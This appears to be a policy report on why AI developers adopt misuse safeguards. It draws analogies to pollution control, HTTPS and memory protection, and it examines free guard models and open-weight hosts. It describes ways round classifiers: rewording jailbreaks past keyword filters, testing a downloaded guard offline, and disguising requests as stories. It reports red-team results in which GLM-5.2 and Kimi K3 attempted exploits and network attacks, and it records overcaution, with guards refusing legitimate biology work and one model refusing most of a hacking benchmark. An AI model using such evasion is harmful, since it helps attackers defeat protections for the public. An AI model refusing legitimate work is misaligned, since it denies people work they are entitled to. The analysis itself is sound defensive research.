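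In 2002, 23% of boilers in the north-eastern programme had post-combustion treatment, compared with 5% in the other states of the later programme and 2% everywhere else. Owners in that last group could buy the same equipment, but they faced looser limits that they could usually meet with combustion modification.

Progress affected the two technologies differently because combustion modification was the default for regulated boilers. It was already cheap and familiar, so further improvements led few additional owners to adopt it. Post-combustion treatment had to improve before owners would choose it over the default. The effect of revenue fits this explanation because every regulated owner had to install something, but wealthier owners could more easily afford the better option.

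Popp also tested whether owners delayed adopting controls because they expected the technology to improve, using recent growth in the stock of knowledge to measure their expectations. The results give some support to this idea, but not all are statistically significant.

The estimates for progress are much less certain than those for regulation. The stock of knowledge is the same for every boiler in a given year, so the model can't fully separate progress from anything else that changed over time. Estimates of the effect on post-combustion treatment range from 9% to 41% a year across versions of the model, though Popp distrusts the highest figures because the variables in those versions are too closely correlated. When Popp let the baseline chance of adoption change over time, the estimated effects of knowledge became unrealistic, while the other results stayed the same. The estimates of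 regional effects also have weaknesses, because relatively few boilers installed post-combustion treatment and some owners were probably preparing for even stricter limits they knew were coming.

Foreign inventions helped American plants, but apparently only after American research had adapted them to local conditions. *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion* bases this conclusion partly on a measure that combines new American patents with the existing stock of foreign knowledge. The final report on the wider project, *International Innovation & Diffusion of Environmental Technologies*, also found that inventors responded to new rules in their own country but not to rules abroad.

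The patent evidence is mixed. Popp found a burst of American patents on post-combustion treatment once American rules tightened in the 1990s. Yeh and colleagues found no such rise and suggest that American companies licensed Japanese and German designs. They used different patent categories from Popp's and measured each country's patents in those categories relative to its patents in all fields, so their measure might not show a rise in the number of American patents.

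### Chlorine plants that closed instead of converting

*The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion* (Snyder, Miller and Stavins, 2003) examined American chlorine plants from 1976 to 2001 and found that regulation can replace an old technology without leading existing plants to convert. Chlorine manufacturers pass electricity through salt water in one of three kinds of cell. Mercury cells can release a persistent poison, and diaphragm cells contain asbestos. Membrane cells, the newest and cleanest, grew from less than 1% of capacity in 1975 to 20% in 2001.

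The researchers used the same kind of hazard model as Popp. Only eight of the 51 plants in their main analysis converted to membrane cells. None of the rules on chlorine production had a statistically significant effect on conversion. Mercury plants faced stricter rules than diaphragm plants but were no more likely to convert. With only eight conversions, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

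Cost influenced whether plants converted. They converted less often when the price of chlorine was high, perhaps because stopping production would have lost them more money. Plants that shared a site with a paper mill or plastics factory were also less likely to convert. AI developers could face a similar problem if adding a safeguard means delaying a profitable product or changing several systems that depend on one another.

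Rules on chlorine plants' customers had a larger effect. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, many of which contain chlorine, and a 1998 rule made paper mills reduce their releases of chlorine compounds. A typical chlorine plant had a 2.1% chance of closing in a given year. The researchers estimate that the Montreal Protocol raised this by about 15 percentage points for the plants it affected, and the paper rule by about 11. The plants that closed mostly used the older cells, so the share of cleaner capacity rose.

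These estimates are uncertain because they lose statistical significance when the model allows the underlying chance of closure to change over time. Still, closures contributed more to the spread of membrane cells than conversions did. A regulator who looked only at the rising share of clean capacity could wrongly conclude that the old plants had converted.

### Energy-saving equipment

Firms have more reason to adopt equipment that saves them money. Since 1976, a US government programme has sent teams of university engineering students and staff to small and medium-sized factories to recommend ways of saving energy. The visits are free, and the teams later call to ask which recommendations the factory carried out. *Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) analysed about 39,000 recommendations made to 9,034 factories between 1981 and 2000.

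The average project cost $7,400 and would save about $5,600 a year, with an average payback time of 1.29 years. The factories adopted 53% of the projects, though nobody required them to. They would have adopted some of these without the visit, and Anderson and Newell can't say how many. But the result shows that firms voluntarily adopt many technologies when they receive the benefit themselves.

Factories also often declined projects. Their choices imply that they typically wanted a project to pay for itself within one or two years, equivalent to a return of 50–100% a year. Some of the rejected projects probably had costs the engineers left out of their estimates, such as a temporary shutdown. Others were probably rejected because of internal budgets or bureaucracy. For example, projects to change a factory's operations were cheap and paid back quickly, but factories adopted only half of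 them.

Anderson and Newell conclude that firms were about 40% more responsive to upfront costs than to annual savings. A 10% higher cost lowered the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while 10% higher savings raised it by about 0.6 points. In a simple calculation, the two changes should have equal and opposite effects, because each changes the time a project takes to pay for itself by a similar amount.

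They note that the economists Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins found the same pattern in 1995. *Empirical Analyses*, part of a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, says that study analyzed what influenced the use of insulation in new American homes between 1979 and 1988.

The energy research is encouraging for AI safeguards that benefit the company running them. If a tutoring company wants a filter because schools ask for one, a free guard model that takes a day to install could make adoption much more likely. Lower running costs would probably matter less, and even then many companies might not install a filter. The research gives no reason to expect a company to adopt a safeguard that doesn't benefit it, because the factories benefited from lower energy bills.

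### How available technology can lead to rules

Cheaper equipment can also increase adoption by making governments more willing to require it. Lovely and Popp (2008), in *Trade, Technology, and the Environment*, observed that countries that began to regulate coal plants after 1980 generally did so at much lower incomes than countries that had regulated earlier. Most countries that limited sulphur dioxide before 1980 had incomes of roughly $15,000 to $20,000 per person at the time, in 1995 dollars.

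They attribute this to the pioneers' rules, which had already produced the technology. In their model, a government weighs its citizens' welfare against political contributions from coal, electricity and manufacturing companies. A pollution limit reduces these companies' profits, so the government loses contributions if it imposes one. When the equipment gets cheaper, a limit reduces profits less, and the government loses less in contributions by imposing it.

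To test this, Lovely and Popp studied when 39 countries adopted limits between 1980 and 2000, again using patents to measure technology. The world's stock of patents is the same for every country in a given year, so they could not separate its direct effect from other changes over time. Instead, they looked at whether technological progress had a larger effect in countries more open to trade, which could import the equipment more easily.

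Openness to trade gave countries easier access to pollution-control technology, which made them more likely to regulate sulphur dioxide. But openness also made regulation harder, because companies facing foreign competitors couldn't pass the cost on to their customers. At the 1980 level of technology, the second effect was stronger, so more open countries were less likely to regulate. The first effect became stronger once the stock of knowledge had roughly doubled, in 1990 or 1993 depending on the measure of openness.

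The evidence for nitrogen oxides is weaker. For mild limits, the effect was about a third as large and disappeared when openness was measured differently. For limits strict enough to require post-combustion treatment, access to technology had no significant effect. Most countries that adopted the strict limits were rich. The main exceptions were in Eastern Europe, where countries that wanted to join the European Union had to meet its standards.

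This indirect route is therefore plausible, but the study doesn't show that it worked for the expensive equipment in Popp's boiler study. Politics also affected the timing, since no country in the sample adopted a sulphur dioxide limit in a year when it was electing its chief executive.

Similarly, a legislature would probably meet less resistance to requiring an AI safeguard that added 1% to a company's computing costs than one that added 24%. Anthropic's savings could make such a rule easier to pass and so increase adoption even at companies that would never have installed a safeguard just because it was cheap. Small developers could still object to costs other than computing.

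### Where the comparison with AI safeguards holds and fails

The comparison is closest for an AI company whose customers, employees and investors don't care about misuse. Popp's results suggest that a lower price alone would persuade few of these companies to adopt safeguards. Developers also have to train probes on their own models, much as American engineers had to adjust Japanese equipment to American coal.

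A company under a weak requirement may also choose the cheapest option that meets it. Most boiler owners installed combustion modification, which cut emissions of the gas by well under half. An AI developer that only has to show that it runs some safeguard could similarly choose one that stops careless users but few others.

AI developers often gain more from a safeguard than a power plant gains from a scrubber. This helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI adopted expensive safeguards, while few power plants installed catalytic reduction before a rule required it. The pollution studies therefore probably understate how many AI companies would adopt safeguards voluntarily, at least among those with a reputation to protect.

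A safeguard that wrongly refuses legitimate requests can drive customers away even if it costs nothing to run. Pollution control also has no equivalent of these false refusals. A scrubber uses some energy and raises the price of electricity, but the customer's lights work as before.

On the other hand, runtime safeguards are easier to replace than pollution controls. A power plant that buys equipment for tens of millions of dollars will usually keep it for decades, while a company that rents a guard model has no such commitment. An early rule is therefore less likely to leave AI companies with outdated technology, unless it requires a specific technology.

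An abatement cost curve is also much harder to draw for misuse than for pollution. A power plant can measure the tons of gas leaving its chimney before and after it installs pollution controls. An AI company can count blocked requests, but it usually doesn't know which of them would have led to harm, or how many dangerous ones it missed.

The most important difference is that attackers change their requests when a classifier blocks them, whereas pollution doesn't adapt to the filter. A catalyst that removes 85% of nitrogen oxides in tests will remove about the same share in use as long as the plant maintains it, though coal with more sulphur can wear it out. Google's probe for detecting cyberattacks, by contrast, missed far more harmful requests once a language model had disguised them as stories.

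Developers have to keep retraining their classifiers as attackers find new ways around them, and this may use up some of the money they save on computation. A power plant has to replace worn-out catalyst, but it doesn't have to keep redesigning its equipment, because the gas doesn't adapt to the controls.

Attackers can also move to another company, whereas pollution doesn't move to another power plant. If ten plants emit the same amount and nine install equipment that removes 90% of their emissions, the total falls by 81%. If ten companies offer equally capable AI models and nine install safeguards that stop 90% of misuse, misuse also falls by 81%, provided that attackers are spread evenly and never try another company. But an attacker determined enough to try all ten will find the unprotected one and get help there.

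Real models aren't equally capable, so an attacker who has to use a weaker one may get worse help. Many people who misuse AI also give up easily. But the harm that the most determined attackers can do depends largely on the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose. A company that ignores cheap safeguards can therefore do harm far out of proportion to its market share.

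## What smaller developers do when safeguards are free

Unlike scrubbers, some guard models are free, and a small AI developer can download one and use it commercially. Under the threshold model, every firm that benefits at all from a safeguard should adopt it when the price is zero. In practice, the firm still has other costs, and a free guard model may not protect against the misuse that matters most.

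### The free guard models

The table describes four free guard models. The last column gives scores on WildGuardTest, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts. The scores come from *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, a technical page by the French developer Mistral about its own guard.

| Guard model | Developer | Parameters | How it classifies a message | Score on general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Uses a fixed list of harm categories | 74.3 |
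| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 8 billion | Uses fixed labels, including "controversial" for borderline cases | 88.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 21 billion (a larger version has 117 billion) | Reads the operator's policy and writes out its reasoning | 87.3 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Answers a yes-or-no question that the operator writes | 88.1 |

The score, called F1, combines two measures:

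F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags. A guard needs both to be high to score well. Google's ShieldGemma scored only 46.0 on the same test, so free guards' scores vary widely even on ordinary material. Mistral ran these comparisons to promote its own product, but three of the four guards in the table score within a point of one another, which is an unlikely result for it to make up.

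Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, needs the least computation of the four. It produces a single token, and the software converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about as much computation as Shieldstral to read a message, but it then needs more to write its reasoning. However, Shieldstral answers only one question per call, so a firm with five separate rules has to make five calls or combine the rules into one broad question.

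Developers can also share some of the work of using these models. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an organisation that supports free safety software, spent months with OpenAI testing gpt-oss-safeguard and writing its documentation. The chat platform Discord was among the early testers. ROOST also runs a community where safety staff exchange methods and test results.

### What the firm still has to supply

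A firm that downloads a guard model needs a machine to run it on. Mistral doesn't offer Shieldstral as a paid service, according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so each user has to host it. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) lists a modest hardware requirement of one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard needs an H100, a much more expensive data-centre GPU, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

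A free guard model can cost a small firm more than one rented by the token, because the firm pays for the GPU that runs the free model even when the GPU is idle. Suppose a small GPU rents for $0.50 an hour, or $4,380 for a full year. The small firm in the earlier cost table, with 10 billion tokens a year, could rent a guard model by the token for about $700.

The firm also has to decide what to block. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard come with their own categories, which may not suit the product. The other two need a written policy, and Shieldstral also needs a threshold. To set the threshold, someone has to collect and label examples of the firm's traffic, then count the mistakes at different settings. Someone also has to write code to handle blocked requests and respond to customers who complain.

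*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners about safety tools for open models. It found that the tools often duplicate one another and don't work together, which makes safeguards slower and more expensive to install. This mainly affects developers who use open models, because most closed models come with some filters already running.

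Attackers can also download a free guard. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, quotes the AI safety researcher David Krueger, who warns that open models help people develop ways around the classifiers. An attacker can run the guard on their own computer and try thousands of wordings until one passes, and the firm will never see the failed attempts. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute nevertheless thinks the tool probably suits small companies that couldn't train their own. Robert Trager agrees that releasing such tools is useful, because determined attackers will succeed anyway and the guards can stop less determined ones.

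### LatchBio's biology test

General prompts include insults, threats and requests for help with ordinary crimes. A missed biology request could do far more damage. A few days after Mistral released Shieldstral, LatchBio tested it and five other guards on biology and described the results in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*.

LatchBio took 73 problems from BioSecBench-Refusal, which some of its staff had helped create. Forty were routine research tasks, and the other 33 concealed a threat, such as a disguised pathogen genome or an attempt to get past the screening of DNA orders. The guards can't open attached files, so LatchBio pasted the data into the text. Each guard assessed each problem three times, and LatchBio counted the majority verdict. It gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard a short policy on biological weapons, while the other four guards used their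 built-in categories.

| Guard | Threats caught (of 33) | Legitimate tasks refused (of 40) | Correct verdicts (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 | 22 | 43 |
| WildGuard | 11 | 11 | 40 |
| Nemotron | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 | 11 | 37 |
| Qwen3Guard | Not stated | 14 | Not stated |
| Shieldstral, most accurate threshold | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold reported | 8 | More than 20 | Fewer than 28 |

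Some of these counts were calculated from percentages and comparisons in LatchBio's article. LatchBio reports that Nemotron, Nvidia's guard, was about 28% correct overall, but its rates for the two groups of tasks imply 52%.

The best guard, Llama Guard 4, caught 76% of the threats and refused 55% of the legitimate work. It got 43 of the 73 verdicts right, while a guard that accepted everything would get 40. Its F1 score is about 62%, the same as for a guard that flags everything. With only 73 problems, even the difference between 76% and 55% could be luck, since a guard that flagged both groups at the same rate would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen.

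The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has an F1 of 87% on WildGuardTest, but the F1 for gpt-oss-safeguard on LatchBio's problems is about 31%, though LatchBio doesn't specify which of the two sizes it used. A good score on general prompts therefore doesn't show that a guard detects concealed biological threats well.

On average, Shieldstral rated legitimate tasks as more dangerous than threats, with mean scores of 0.072 and 0.005. Given a random threat and a random legitimate task, it scores the threat higher only 41% of the time. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because a lower threshold that catches more threats also blocks even more legitimate work.

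The guards tended to block tasks that mentioned a well-known disease or hazard. Five of the six blocked a task about a gene drive to control malaria, and four blocked one about a diagnostic test for Ebola. Their labels were often irrelevant. Qwen3Guard classified the malaria task as sexual content. Llama Guard has a category for weapons of mass destruction, but applied it 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to threats. It flagged most of the threats it caught as abuse of a code interpreter, probably because they contained scripts or sequence files.

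Since gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, LatchBio could also look at why it failed. In 84% of its attempts at the concealed threats, it classified the request as harmless. In one case it treated a CRISPR vector (DNA that carries gene-editing tools into cells) as ordinary crop improvement, without doing the analysis that would have revealed the danger. It wrote a median of 343 words when it caught a threat and 141 when it missed one. On routine tasks, though, longer answers were more often wrong, so letting the model reason for longer wouldn't clearly help.

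This test is hard and unusual because its wording, like that of the full benchmark, is designed to mislead a guard that relies on vocabulary. Most of these guards were built for general harms, and only Llama Guard's categories explicitly mention biological weapons. A longer policy written by a biologist might have helped the two guards that accept one. LatchBio tested only checks on the input. A firm could also check the answer, where the danger may be easier to recognise, and the protected model might refuse without a guard. LatchBio has a commercial interest in less restrictive filters, and it wrote or adapted the problems itself.

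Large laboratories had similar trouble with the full benchmark. Wintermute and colleagues also found that products that refused more of the benchmark's concealed threats tended to refuse more of its routine tasks. A small firm with a free guard may therefore not be much worse off on this kind of task than a customer of a large laboratory.

The difference is clearer on more direct requests. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused most of the requests it should have refused and allowed nearly all of the benign ones. The questions were different, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But OpenAI's result came from several layers of safeguards, while a firm that installs a free guard gets only one layer, without the tuning. That may be enough for a tutoring company that wants to keep abuse and sexual content away from children, but it would give a company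 whose model can help design proteins very little protection against a competent attacker.

### Evidence that small firms use them

For most free guard models, the only public figures on use are download counts. The page for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard showed 5,595 downloads in a month in August 2026. The page for Shieldstral showed 166, about a day after its release. These counts measure interest, but not how many products run a guard. A company might download a model once and use it to check a million messages a day, while a researcher might download it fifty times for one experiment, because automated test systems often fetch a fresh copy on every run. A firm that rents the guard from a host doesn't download it at all.

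Surveys cover broader practices. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, 48% of organisations monitored their AI systems in production for accuracy, misuse and changes in performance over time. The share was lower among companies with up to 500 employees, but the report gives it as 9% in one place and 29% in another. Either figure could exaggerate small firms' reluctance, since many had no AI system in production to monitor. The company Pacific AI sponsored the survey, which had 351 respondents recruited partly through newsletters.

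LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has a larger sample, with 1,340 responses from late 2025, about half of them from organisations with fewer than 100 people. About 89% of organisations had tools that record what their AI agents do. These records help developers find faults and could help them investigate misuse afterwards, but they don't block anything. The survey gives no figure for misuse safeguards. In the previous edition, LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024), small companies concentrated on recording tools, while large ones more often combined guardrails with testing before release. LangChain, which sells recording and testing tools, uses "guardrails" to mean anything that keeps an agent on course, so this comparison is only loosely about misuse.

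The code of open-source projects is better evidence than a survey answer, because anyone can inspect it. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity) on the code-sharing site GitHub. At least 143 had approval or authorisation controls, such as asking the user before the agent runs a command. At least 107 could confine the agent to a restricted part of the computer. Only 8 projects, or 5.1%, had tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection or similar attacks. (In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.)

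The controls that most projects had mainly protect the person running the agent from losing files or passwords, while a guard model against misuse protects strangers. The threshold model predicts this pattern, since developers install the safeguards their own users want. But the study doesn't count guard models, and a control that appears in the code may not work or may be switched off.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents, which the developers were asked to correct. It reports that HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, protects its Breeze agents with Purple Llama, Meta's collection of free safety tools that includes Llama Guard. This is evidence that a free tool can be good enough for a commercial product, but it is weak evidence about small firms because HubSpot is a large public company.

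Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for 9 of the 30 agents, though some of those developers may have guardrails that they don't describe. Platforms on which customers build their own agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offered guardrails as optional modules that customers had to switch on. Cloud companies have similar options. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, cites guides to Google Cloud's configurable filters and OpenAI's guardrails. Such guides explain how to turn a filter on but don't include how many customers do.

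Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Their developers already get whatever safeguards OpenAI, Anthropic or Google run, and may see little reason to add their own. A small company can therefore be fairly well protected without a safeguard of its own. Developers that run open-weight models themselves have the most to gain from a free safeguard, but neither the surveys nor the index reports on them separately.

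Small firms say they are held back by a lack of time and staff as well as money. In Gradient Flow's survey, 54% of small companies said that speed to market took priority over AI governance, and 40% cited a lack of budget. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* surveyed 95 teams that already had agents working with real users, and fewer than a third were satisfied with their recording and guardrail tools. Cleanlab benefits from reporting dissatisfaction because it sells products meant to make AI more reliable, but the result fits LatchBio's finding that free guards can be poor at specialised work.

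Cleanlab also found that 42% of companies in regulated industries planned to add oversight features such as approvals and review, compared with 16% of other companies. The two groups differ in many ways besides regulation, and companies may not carry out their plans. Still, the gap is consistent with Popp's finding that rules had a much larger effect on power plants than better technology did.

None of this evidence measures how many small developers run a misuse safeguard, or whether that number rose when free guards appeared. Software security has been through two similar changes, and their results are easier to see.

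### How encryption spread across the web

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a website and its visitors so that nobody else on the network can read or alter it. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a small file in which a trusted organisation confirms who controls the web address. Until the mid-2010s, most site owners bought certificates, installed them by hand and had to remember to renew them.

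Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that gives away the certificates websites need for HTTPS, opened to the public in December 2015. Free software could request, install and renew the certificates automatically. At the time, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over HTTPS. When Let's Encrypt announced its billionth certificate in February 2020, it reported that the share had risen from 58% in June 2017 to 81%, while the number of websites it served had grown from 46 million to 192 million. It had 13 full-time staff and an annual budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per website.

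The price can't explain all of this, because a company called StartCom had already offered free basic certificates for years. But site owners had to apply for them and install them manually. Let's Encrypt removed that work as well as the charge, so hosting companies could encrypt their customers' sites in bulk. In 2016, for example, WordPress.com turned on HTTPS for all the custom web addresses it hosted, and the owners didn't have to do anything.

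Browser makers also put pressure on website owners who had not yet adopted encryption. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or credit card numbers. In July 2018, it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Shops that had never thought about encryption now had customers asking why their websites were unsafe. In the threshold model, the warning raised G, the owner's benefit from adopting, at about the time P fell to almost nothing.

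The effects of free certificates and browser warnings are hard to separate. The encrypted share of page loads rose by about one percentage point a month in the year and a half after Let's Encrypt opened, and by about 0.7 points a month from June 2017 to February 2020. Growth didn't speed up as the warnings spread, but it might have slowed much more without them, because the sites still without HTTPS by then were probably those with the least attentive owners. Google had also given encrypted sites a small advantage in search results since 2014. And because a few very popular sites account for a large share of page loads, the figures are a better measure of what visitors experienced than of how many small sites had converted.

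Free guard models are now at roughly the stage StartCom's certificates were. They cost nothing to download, but each firm has to install and adjust its own. Automating this work would be harder than it was for certificates. The same certificate software works for a bakery and a bank, but a guard that suits a tutoring company will block too much at a biology firm. Unlike a certificate that renews itself, a guard also makes mistakes that annoy customers.

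Chatbots also have no equivalent of the browser warning. Users can't see whether a guard model is checking the conversation, and most have no reason to care, since the victims of misuse are other people. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives a similar warning about a few of the largest developers, but nobody tests thousands of small ones.

### Protections against memory errors

Encryption shows what can happen when a safeguard becomes free and easy to use. The history of memory protection suggests how little computing power a safeguard must use for developers to adopt it. Programs written in C and C++ can accidentally write data outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers have used such errors for decades to take control of computers. Researchers have proposed many defences, but most slow the program down.

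*Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) reviewed these defences and observed that those with an overhead above roughly 10% rarely came into wide use. SoftBound and CETS, used together, prevented nearly the whole class of errors but slowed programs by 116% on average, and the combination remained a research project. The protections that did spread had much lower overhead. One places a secret value next to sensitive data and checks whether it has changed. Another stops the processor from running data as if it were a program. A third, address randomisation, moves parts of the program to unpredictable places in memory.

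These protections were also easy to adopt. They came with compilers (the tools that turn source code into working programs) and operating systems, and most programmers didn't have to change their code. Szekeres and colleagues list compatibility with existing software as a condition for adoption alongside low performance overhead, so the 10% threshold isn't only about speed. It is also a rule of thumb from experience that the review didn't test statistically.

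Address randomisation became more widely used once it slowed programs less. Randomising the main program as well as its libraries slowed it by about 10% on older 32-bit PC processors, and Linux distributions used this full version only for selected programs. The slowdown was far smaller on 64-bit processors, and by 2017 Ubuntu and Debian, two of the most popular distributions, had made full randomisation the default on those processors. The smaller slowdown led a handful of compiler and distribution maintainers to change a setting, which gave thousands of developers the protection without their having to choose it.

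By this standard, Anthropic's classifiers added too much computation for general use in 2025, at 23.7%, but little enough in 2026, at about 1%. A full-sized guard on a small model can double the computation, which is still far above the limit. The comparison is rough because a slower program annoys every user, whereas a company can include the cost of a guard in its prices or run the check while the model is answering. Anthropic and OpenAI also ran safeguards that added well over 10% because they had strong reasons of their own.

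The memory protections with low overhead were weaker than those with high overhead, and attackers soon learned to get around them. Software companies adopted them anyway because they stopped many simpler attacks with almost no overhead. At present, most small developers who run their own models have to set up a guard model themselves. Free guard models could spread as the memory protections did, with the same limits, if small developers received one already running with the model or hosting service and had to make an effort to turn it off.

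## Open-weight models and the companies that host them

A company that publishes a model's weights controls its own service, but it can't control what anyone else runs. When another company hosts the model, the host decides whether to run a guard model with it. A host could provide a guard model that is already running to thousands of small developers, much as programmers got memory protection through their compilers.

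### Three decisions about one model

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The protection around the model depends on three separate decisions.

| Decision | Who decides | Possible safeguards | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build into the weights | Z.ai | Refusal training, removing dangerous material from the training data | Everyone, until someone modifies the model |
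| What to run on Z.ai's own service | Z.ai | Guard models, probes, account review | Z.ai's customers |
| What to run elsewhere | Each inference provider, company or private user | The same tools, if they choose to use them | The customers of that provider or company |

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider it very valuable for developers to release runtime safeguards with the weights, but note that anyone with the model can easily disable them. In the threshold model, G is negative for a person who wants to misuse an AI model, so they would reject even a free safeguard.

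Developers have some influence over hosts through licences. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, compared four Chinese model families and found that most came with licences that allow almost any use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 was slightly stricter, requiring attribution from companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A developer could use a similar clause to require large hosts to run a safeguard. Such a clause might work against companies that fear a lawsuit but would do little about private users. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

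The size of the best open models also limits who can run them. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Even at one byte per parameter, the weights need more than five of Nvidia's H200 data-centre GPUs, so most users will go through a host. But a well-funded attacker can rent the hardware and run the model privately, and the company that rents out the machines normally doesn't see the prompts or outputs.

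Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed models stay useful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. If the gap stays about this wide, a perfect safeguard on a closed model would keep a new hacking ability from attackers for roughly half a year.

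### What DeepSeek runs on its own service

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safeguard that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, runs on its own service but doesn't provide to people who download its models. Software compares each user message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, along with eleven written safety standards. V3 lists any standards that the answer breaks, and the system decides whether to retract the answer.

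The system is a cascade with a keyword list as its first stage. Having V3 review every conversation would take a lot of computation, because V3 uses as many parameters per token as R1, the model it checks. One of the eleven standards covers weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking. Others cover profanity, invented personal data and compliance with local policies, so the system is mainly a general content filter.

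DeepSeek tested both models with and without the system on 1,120 questions about sensitive subjects, half in Chinese and half in English. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
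| R1 with the safeguard | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with the safeguard | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |

When run without a safeguard, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreak attempts, about twenty times the rate on DeepSeek's own service. But the test probably overstates how well the keyword list works, because DeepSeek attached each jailbreak to one of the original questions, which usually left in the words that trigger a review. An attacker who rewords the question might avoid the review.

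DeepSeek advises other companies that offer R1 to run a similar system, and it published the full instructions it gives V3, so a host can copy much of the design for free. However, R1's licence lets a host offer the model without such a system.

### Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested how the model responds when a host adds no safeguards. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers, and gave the model 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

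GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when it worked as an agent and the request didn't sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits for known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and it never refused, although each task could run for up to 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

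CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on, but tested Z.ai's model on its own. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of Z.ai's refusal training, but it accurately reflects what a customer gets from a host that runs no safeguard.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. The malicious purpose was explicit in CAISI's requests, which may explain why GLM-5.2 refused many of those but none of SaferAI's. A model that refuses nearly a whole hacking benchmark, as Opus 4.7 did, will probably also refuse some legitimate requests from security professionals.

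The British and American institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. At that point, Moonshot could still have put any safeguard around the model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network.

K3 was less capable than the best American models. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 exploit tasks, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so in about 20. The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards for these tests, so the scores compare ability rather than protection. The simulated network also had no defenders.

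Computing cost probably doesn't explain why Z.ai and Moonshot offered so little protection. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI. It could afford a safeguard that adds 1% to the cost of serving a model.

Z.ai showed some caution with GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay, then released the weights under a permissive licence. In the threshold model, Z.ai's G was high enough to justify a two-week delay but not permanent restrictions.

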